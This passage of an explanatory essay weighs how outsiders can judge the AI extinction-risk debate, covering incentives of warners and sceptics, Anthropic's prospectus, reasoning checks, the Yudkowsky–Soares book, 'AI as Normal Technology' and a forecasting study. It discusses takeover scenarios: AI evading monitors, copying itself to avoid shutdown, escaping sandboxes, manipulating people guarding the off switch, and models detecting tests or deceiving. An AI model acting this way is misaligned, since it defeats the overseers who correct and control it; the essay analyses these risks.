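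The sum is least clear in Coxon's case. Alexander writes that he probably gave up millions. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees there have to stay six before any shares vest, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Nobody has reported how many shares he was due. If they vested evenly over four years, which is common in the industry but unconfirmed here, staying two more months would have secured him about an eighth of them, and he would have had to stay the full four years to get all the rest.

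Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he attacked in the same post. He also admitted in the interview that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, though he feared it would. Someone seeking publicity would probably have left out that admission.

The invented speaker who warned half the time for selfish reasons would no longer have those reasons if warning cost him two million dollars, and his warning would again multiply the odds by five. It would not multiply them by more, because a sincerely mistaken person would give up the money as readily as someone who is right. Kokotajlo and Coxon therefore deserve the same hearing as an honest expert with nothing at stake, but the listener still has to decide how often such experts are wrong.

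### Extinction in a prospectus

When Anthropic sold shares, it had to disclose its fears about AI in a legal document. In its prospectus, public since 26 October 2026, the company warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters, which saw the phrase in a draft in September, observed that few if any companies had ever suggested their product could lead to human extinction (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). People have read the sentence as candour, legal protection and promotion.

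The legal reading explains most of it. American companies have to disclose the risks to their business when they sell shares, and investors can sue over important omissions. After Hubinger's post, any competent lawyer would have insisted on the sentence, and Nolan quotes the filing as acknowledging that the concern exists even "within our organization". Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's is still unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, or about 28%. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave its risks about 14% of its prospectus, though the comparison isn't quite fair because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and internet access.

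The document also contains some promotion. The founders' letter says that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* points out that the company presents its share sale as a step towards reducing the danger. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the filing plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem, and tries hard to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, this counts against the hype theory, because a company that profited from frightening people would have done more of it in the one document every investor was going to consult.

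The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence until it had to do so in a filing that its officers sign. This is partly right, but the famous sentence carried less risk for the company than most of the filing. Lawyers would have wanted it there whether the danger was large or small, so by the arithmetic above it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

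The narrower admissions are stronger evidence of candour, because customers could easily hold them against Anthropic. The company says that its models may detect when they are being tested, which significantly limits how well it can judge their safety, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. The filing omits how much the company spends on safety, however. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

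### The sceptics' money

Sceptics have the same kinds of interests. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is worth about $3 billion, according to Alexander. It is trying to build an alternative to language models. LeCun gains if investors think language models are a dead end and if governments leave AI developers alone, and he argues for both. The timing of his views counts in his favour, as it does for Amodei, because he published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019, years before he had a company to promote. But Meta was paying him at the time, so unlike Amodei's fear, his scepticism doesn't predate his having a stake.

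Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which strict rules might hurt. He said he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, so he meant it to influence policy. In his own terms, he could be a "bootlegger", someone who stands to profit from a policy, with sincere believers in free markets as the "Baptists" who support it on principle. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while advising the president on it. He denied any conflict of interest.

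Both sides spend money on politics. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Brockman, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side early in 2026. Leicht thinks that conspicuous industry spending has already led some candidates to stop talking about AI. Brockman's funding counts against the capture theory in particular, because he wouldn't be paying to defeat heavy regulation if the leading companies were secretly united in wanting it.

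Critics who own no shares still have an incentive to please their audiences. Marcus writes a newsletter and books about what AI can't do, and Bender and Hanna sell a book called *The AI Con*. Their readers would be disappointed to hear that the danger was serious. Yudkowsky has the same incentive, since his readers would be disappointed to hear that it wasn't. Kantrowitz's remark about podcasts and book deals applies to all of them, and to journalists who make their living by reassuring the public.

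The same arithmetic applies to a warning and to reassurance from someone with a stake in the matter. If a sceptic is twice as likely to say "don't worry" when the danger is small as when it is large, hearing him say it lowers the listener's estimate that the danger is large from 2% to about 1%. If he would say it either way to protect his company, her estimate stays at 2%.

She also stays there if she decides that Amodei is a bootlegger. His warning then gives her no evidence, so her estimate of the risk should be what it would have been had he never spoken. Many people who make the charge go further and treat a bad motive as evidence that the danger is smaller. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* is a reply to Andreessen from Point Nine, a venture capital firm with much the same interests as his. It objects that he psychoanalyses worried people and devotes little more than one sentence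 to the danger itself, saying that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on anyone's shareholdings.

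## Judging the arguments without being an expert

A listener who sets motives aside can still check more of the arguments than she might expect. Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only people in a field can check, from exoteric ones, which outsiders can check too. Whether training will give a model goals of its own is an esoteric question. But both sides also rely heavily on exoteric claims, such as how quickly factories adopted electricity or whether governments have ever stopped a profitable technology in time.

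A reader without expertise can also look at how someone argues. It is a good sign if they explain how each step would cause the next, keep their definitions fixed, name evidence that would change their mind, state the opposing case fairly, and admit when they have changed their view.

### Signs of careful reasoning

When an argument lays out each step from cause to effect, a listener can see which step to dispute. In the post that NDTV quotes, Hubinger gave some of these steps by naming recursive self-improvement as his main worry, but he didn't explain how the resulting system would kill everyone. The claim that "we can always turn it off" also leaves out steps, namely who would notice the danger and whether they could act in time.

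People on both sides of the debate use terms for AI risk loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, was just as imprecise when he criticised the attention given to "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Someone who treats such terms as interchangeable can give good evidence for a catastrophe and then claim to have shown that extinction is likely, or refute one silly doomsday story and then dismiss every long-term risk.

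A listener can check with simple arithmetic whether someone is open to evidence. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, imagine a woman called Alice who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would then raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't happen, she has to lower her estimate to about 15.7%, because the two possibilities must average out to what she believes now:

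0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

Anyone can spot the mistake in saying that an incident would be alarming but that years without one wouldn't be at all reassuring. Someone who thinks the attack on Hugging Face supports his warnings should be able to say how much less worried he would be if the summer had passed without an incident. LeCun calls such incidents totally preventable, and he should likewise be able to say how many more it would take to worry him.

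CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends rating the strength of the evidence for a risk separately from the strength of the evidence against it. Someone who rates both as weak is guessing, but a single percentage would not show that.

A fair summary of the opposing case is one that its supporters would accept. *Nature* failed this test in a 2023 editorial that told readers to stop worrying about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the journal for dismissing the concerns of scientists such as Stuart Russell as "fearmongering narratives" and comparing them to a magician's sleight of hand, without a comparable body of expertise on the other side. People who warn about AI risk fail the same test when they describe every sceptic as someone who hasn't read the arguments.

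A change of mind is useful mainly when the person explains the reason for it. Pinker's admission that he underestimated language models makes him easier to trust on the points where he hasn't changed his mind.

Goldman's warning that skill in debate can mislead applies most to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks a confident manner is least trustworthy where people are paid well for it, as they are in courtrooms. The same may be true of the lecture circuit. Yudkowsky has been answering the same objections for more than twenty years, so he would probably have a reply ready for anything LeCun said, but that would show practice as much as knowledge.

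The five signs can mislead too, since a crank can write an orderly chain of causes. They show whether a listener can check someone's reasoning, but she still has to check it.

### Does a warning need a scenario?

Coxon did badly by the first of these signs. He wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (CityNews, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026). A reporter at Fortune (2026) took his warning seriously but complained that it offered no proof and no specific examples that the public or regulators could act on. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called doomsday arguments in general "sci-fi" and said they appeal to a childish style of thinking.

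Coxon was vague mostly about the last step of his argument. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. He also said he expects the systems to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources, in the words Fortune quotes, but he didn't explain how this would lead to everyone's death.

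The lack of a specific scenario is a serious problem for a regulator, who has to know whether to guard DNA laboratories or power stations, but a smaller one for someone estimating the risk. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, so someone who predicted one exact sequence of events would be more persuasive and almost certainly wrong.

Warners often answer with chess. An amateur who sits down against the world champion can be almost sure of losing without foreseeing any of his moves, and if she could foresee them she would be as good as he is. Chess ratings make this precise. If a player's rating is d points below her opponent's, the share of the points she can expect to win is

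1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

A chess player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect to score about 9%, counting a draw as half a win. If she is rated 800 points below, she can expect about 1%. People can therefore be confident of a result without knowing how it will happen.

Sceptics reply that a chess player's 800-point lead is calculated from games already played, whereas no superintelligence has ever competed against humanity. The comparison also assumes that greater intelligence would give a machine that kind of advantage over eight billion people, which is the point in dispute. Chess players start with equal pieces, but humanity would start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. A large enough head start can outweigh skill even in chess, where a decent club player can beat a world champion who starts without his queen and both rooks.

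People who warn about AI risk can answer that companies are supplying the equivalent of chess pieces by giving AI agents money, computer code and internet access. This is a good answer, and it makes part of the claim testable. Researchers can measure whether each new model gets past the same human monitors more often than the last, or persuades more people to do something they had meant to refuse. A steadily growing advantage across many such contests would support the comparison with chess, and a levelling off would count against it.

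The chess reply therefore means that Coxon doesn't have to know which moves an AI would make. But anyone who warns about AI still has to explain why it would become so much stronger than people and why it would act against them.

### A book and an essay from 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares answer both questions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. Those goals will only loosely match what the trainers wanted, much as people evolved a taste for energy-rich food but then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and it would win any conflict over them.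 Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. They conclude that governments should ban the development of superintelligence everywhere and monitor large collections of AI chips.

The chain of causes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is very clear, and so is the claim, since "everyone dies" is meant literally. The book also tells a detailed story about an AI called Sable, while warning readers that real events would go differently.

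The philosopher Will MacAskill, who takes the danger of AI seriously, found several of the links weak. He objected that AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their creations and test them before release. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares treated any misalignment as catastrophic, which is a failure to keep a definition fixed. A system whose goals are slightly off may be annoying or harmful without threatening the whole planet. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in ability, an assumption it doesn't properly defend. If progress is gradual, engineers can practise on weaker systems first.

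Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably reply to Collier that even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first one strong enough to overpower people, and tests on weaker systems may not show what it will do. But this reply makes it hard to name evidence that would change their minds. They cite cases in which current models cheated or deceived people as signs of trouble, but good behaviour hardly reassures them, because a model may be too weak to rebel or may be hiding its intentions. If bad behaviour is evidence of danger, its absence must be at least slight evidence against it. Sigal Samuel complained in Vox that their book presents a worldview more than an argument.

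Their record on the other two signs is mixed. They answer many objections in an online supplement, though MacAskill had hoped for more engagement with criticism of their earlier work and more revision in light of modern AI. Yudkowsky did once change his mind about building a superintelligence. He helped found his institute to build one, but within a few years he decided that it would be deadly by default.

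Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* five months before the book. By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They treat inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products well as separate steps. The last step depends on how fast organisations change. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them. Hospitals and other places where mistakes kill people change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. They argue that people can withhold power from a clever system by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

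"AI as Normal Technology" lays out its chain of causes about as clearly as the book does, and people outside the AI field can check more of the links. A historian, for example, can check its claims about factories. But the word "normal" caused confusion, because the paper uses it to describe AI now, to predict its future and to recommend how governments should treat it. A reader who accepts the description may think she has to accept the prediction too.

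Narayanan and Kapoor do much better than Yudkowsky and Soares at naming evidence that could test their view. They predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both claims without building a superintelligence. They and the *AI 2027* team later wrote a joint list of points on which they agree, which is a good sign of fairness. One point was that if AI as capable as people at nearly everything arrived and spread within this decade, it would not be a normal technology. Much of the remaining dispute therefore depends on whether such AI is coming soon.

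The AI Futures Project replied to the essay that people were already adopting AI very quickly, often without waiting for their employers' permission. A more serious problem with the case for slow change is that slow adoption by hospitals does little to hold back AI companies that use their own AI for research. The safeguards also work only if companies use them, and in September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had been too confident about this. That admission weakens their conclusion, although it reflects well on their reasoning.

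The essay shows more of the five signs than the book does, which makes it easier to correct. But it could still be wrong about the risk of losing control, so its good method alone doesn't show that disaster is unlikely.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether careful people would move closer together if they argued for long enough, as they should if careful reasoning were enough to settle the dispute. It published the results in March 2024. To answer critics of its 2022 tournament, it chose only 22 people and gave them a single subject.

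The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. In the tournament, they had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of these concerned participants. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. Everyone argued in an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each was asked to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

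| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The question covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4, and their opponents' arguments had little influence on those three.

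Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers largely matched the arguments the other side had given. The sceptics could explain why alignment is hard, and the concerned participants could describe the obstacles to killing everyone. Some people still felt misunderstood, and someone can repeat an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

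The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best of the roughly 250 that they and the organisers came up with was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised her estimate of catastrophe to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

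Arithmetic partly explains the small effect. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of moving to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% already accounts for her whole estimate. The crux's wording matters too, because two people could watch the same incident in 2029 and disagree about whether it counted. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether an AI would qualify by restarting copies of itself or only by breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

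Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. Faster economic growth by 2030 would not have changed the median person's risk estimate on either side. The sceptics would not have been alarmed if AI solved new mathematical problems; their median estimate in that case was 0.12%. So by their own account, AI's recent successes in mathematics should not make them much more worried.

The larger differences were about the longer term. Both sides thought AI would probably outdo people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned participants). But the concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The two sides gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population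 or widespread misery (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned participants). They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

These estimates reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. A listener can't easily tell which starting point is better, and both are consistent with good reasoning.

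People on each side also said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would have dropped to 6% if respected alignment researchers became much less worried. So even people who had spent weeks on the arguments planned to rely partly on other people's judgment.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in such exercises said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists could usually run an experiment together, but nobody can test predictions about the year 2100 that way. The institute also studied very few people and chose them because they disagreed, so its study shows that the dispute can continue after a long and mostly civil argument, but not how common either view is.

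### Testing the sceptics' arguments

Arguments that AI poses an existential risk get most of the scrutiny because their conclusion is more startling. Swoboda and colleagues examined three popular arguments against worrying about that risk, writing each one out as numbered premises and checking which premises were weak. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the side of those who warn about AI, but readers can check the premises themselves.

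The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms by feeding hype, giving technology executives too much influence and turning politicians' attention to the future. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction were distracting politicians. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real.

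The second argument is that AI can cause a disaster only if people are careless, greedy or bad at regulating it, and since we already have good reasons to tackle those faults, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes is similar. Swoboda and colleagues object that the first premise is either doubtful or empty. It is doubtful because researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. If a defender replies that this too would be a human failing, the premise becomes true of every technology and we learn nothing about AI from it. The conclusion doesn't follow easily either, because people may have to study takeovers to learn which kinds of carelessness matter. For example, an engineer can't say how strong a sandbox should be without asking what a system trying to escape could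 do.

The third argument is that humanity will pass several checkpoints before any catastrophe and can stop at each one. People could decline to build a superintelligence, refuse to give it weapons, keep control of the resources it needs or switch it off. In 2016 the former Google chief Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice a murderous AI and turn off the computers, though he has since become more worried. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work because a superintelligence, by definition, greatly exceeds people in virtually every area, including planning and persuasion. It could probably earn money on the financial markets or manipulate the people guarding the switch.

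This objection has the same fault as the chess reply. A definition can't show that companies will ever build such a system, or that being better at planning is enough to get past a locked door. A sceptic who doubts that intelligence brings that much power has no reason to give up the later checkpoints.

The earliest checkpoint holds up best against the criticism. Pinker wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" was simple: "don't build one." Yudkowsky and Soares give the same advice, but they expect companies to go ahead unless governments stop them, whereas Pinker treats the decision as easy. A listener can judge that disagreement from how companies and governments behave.
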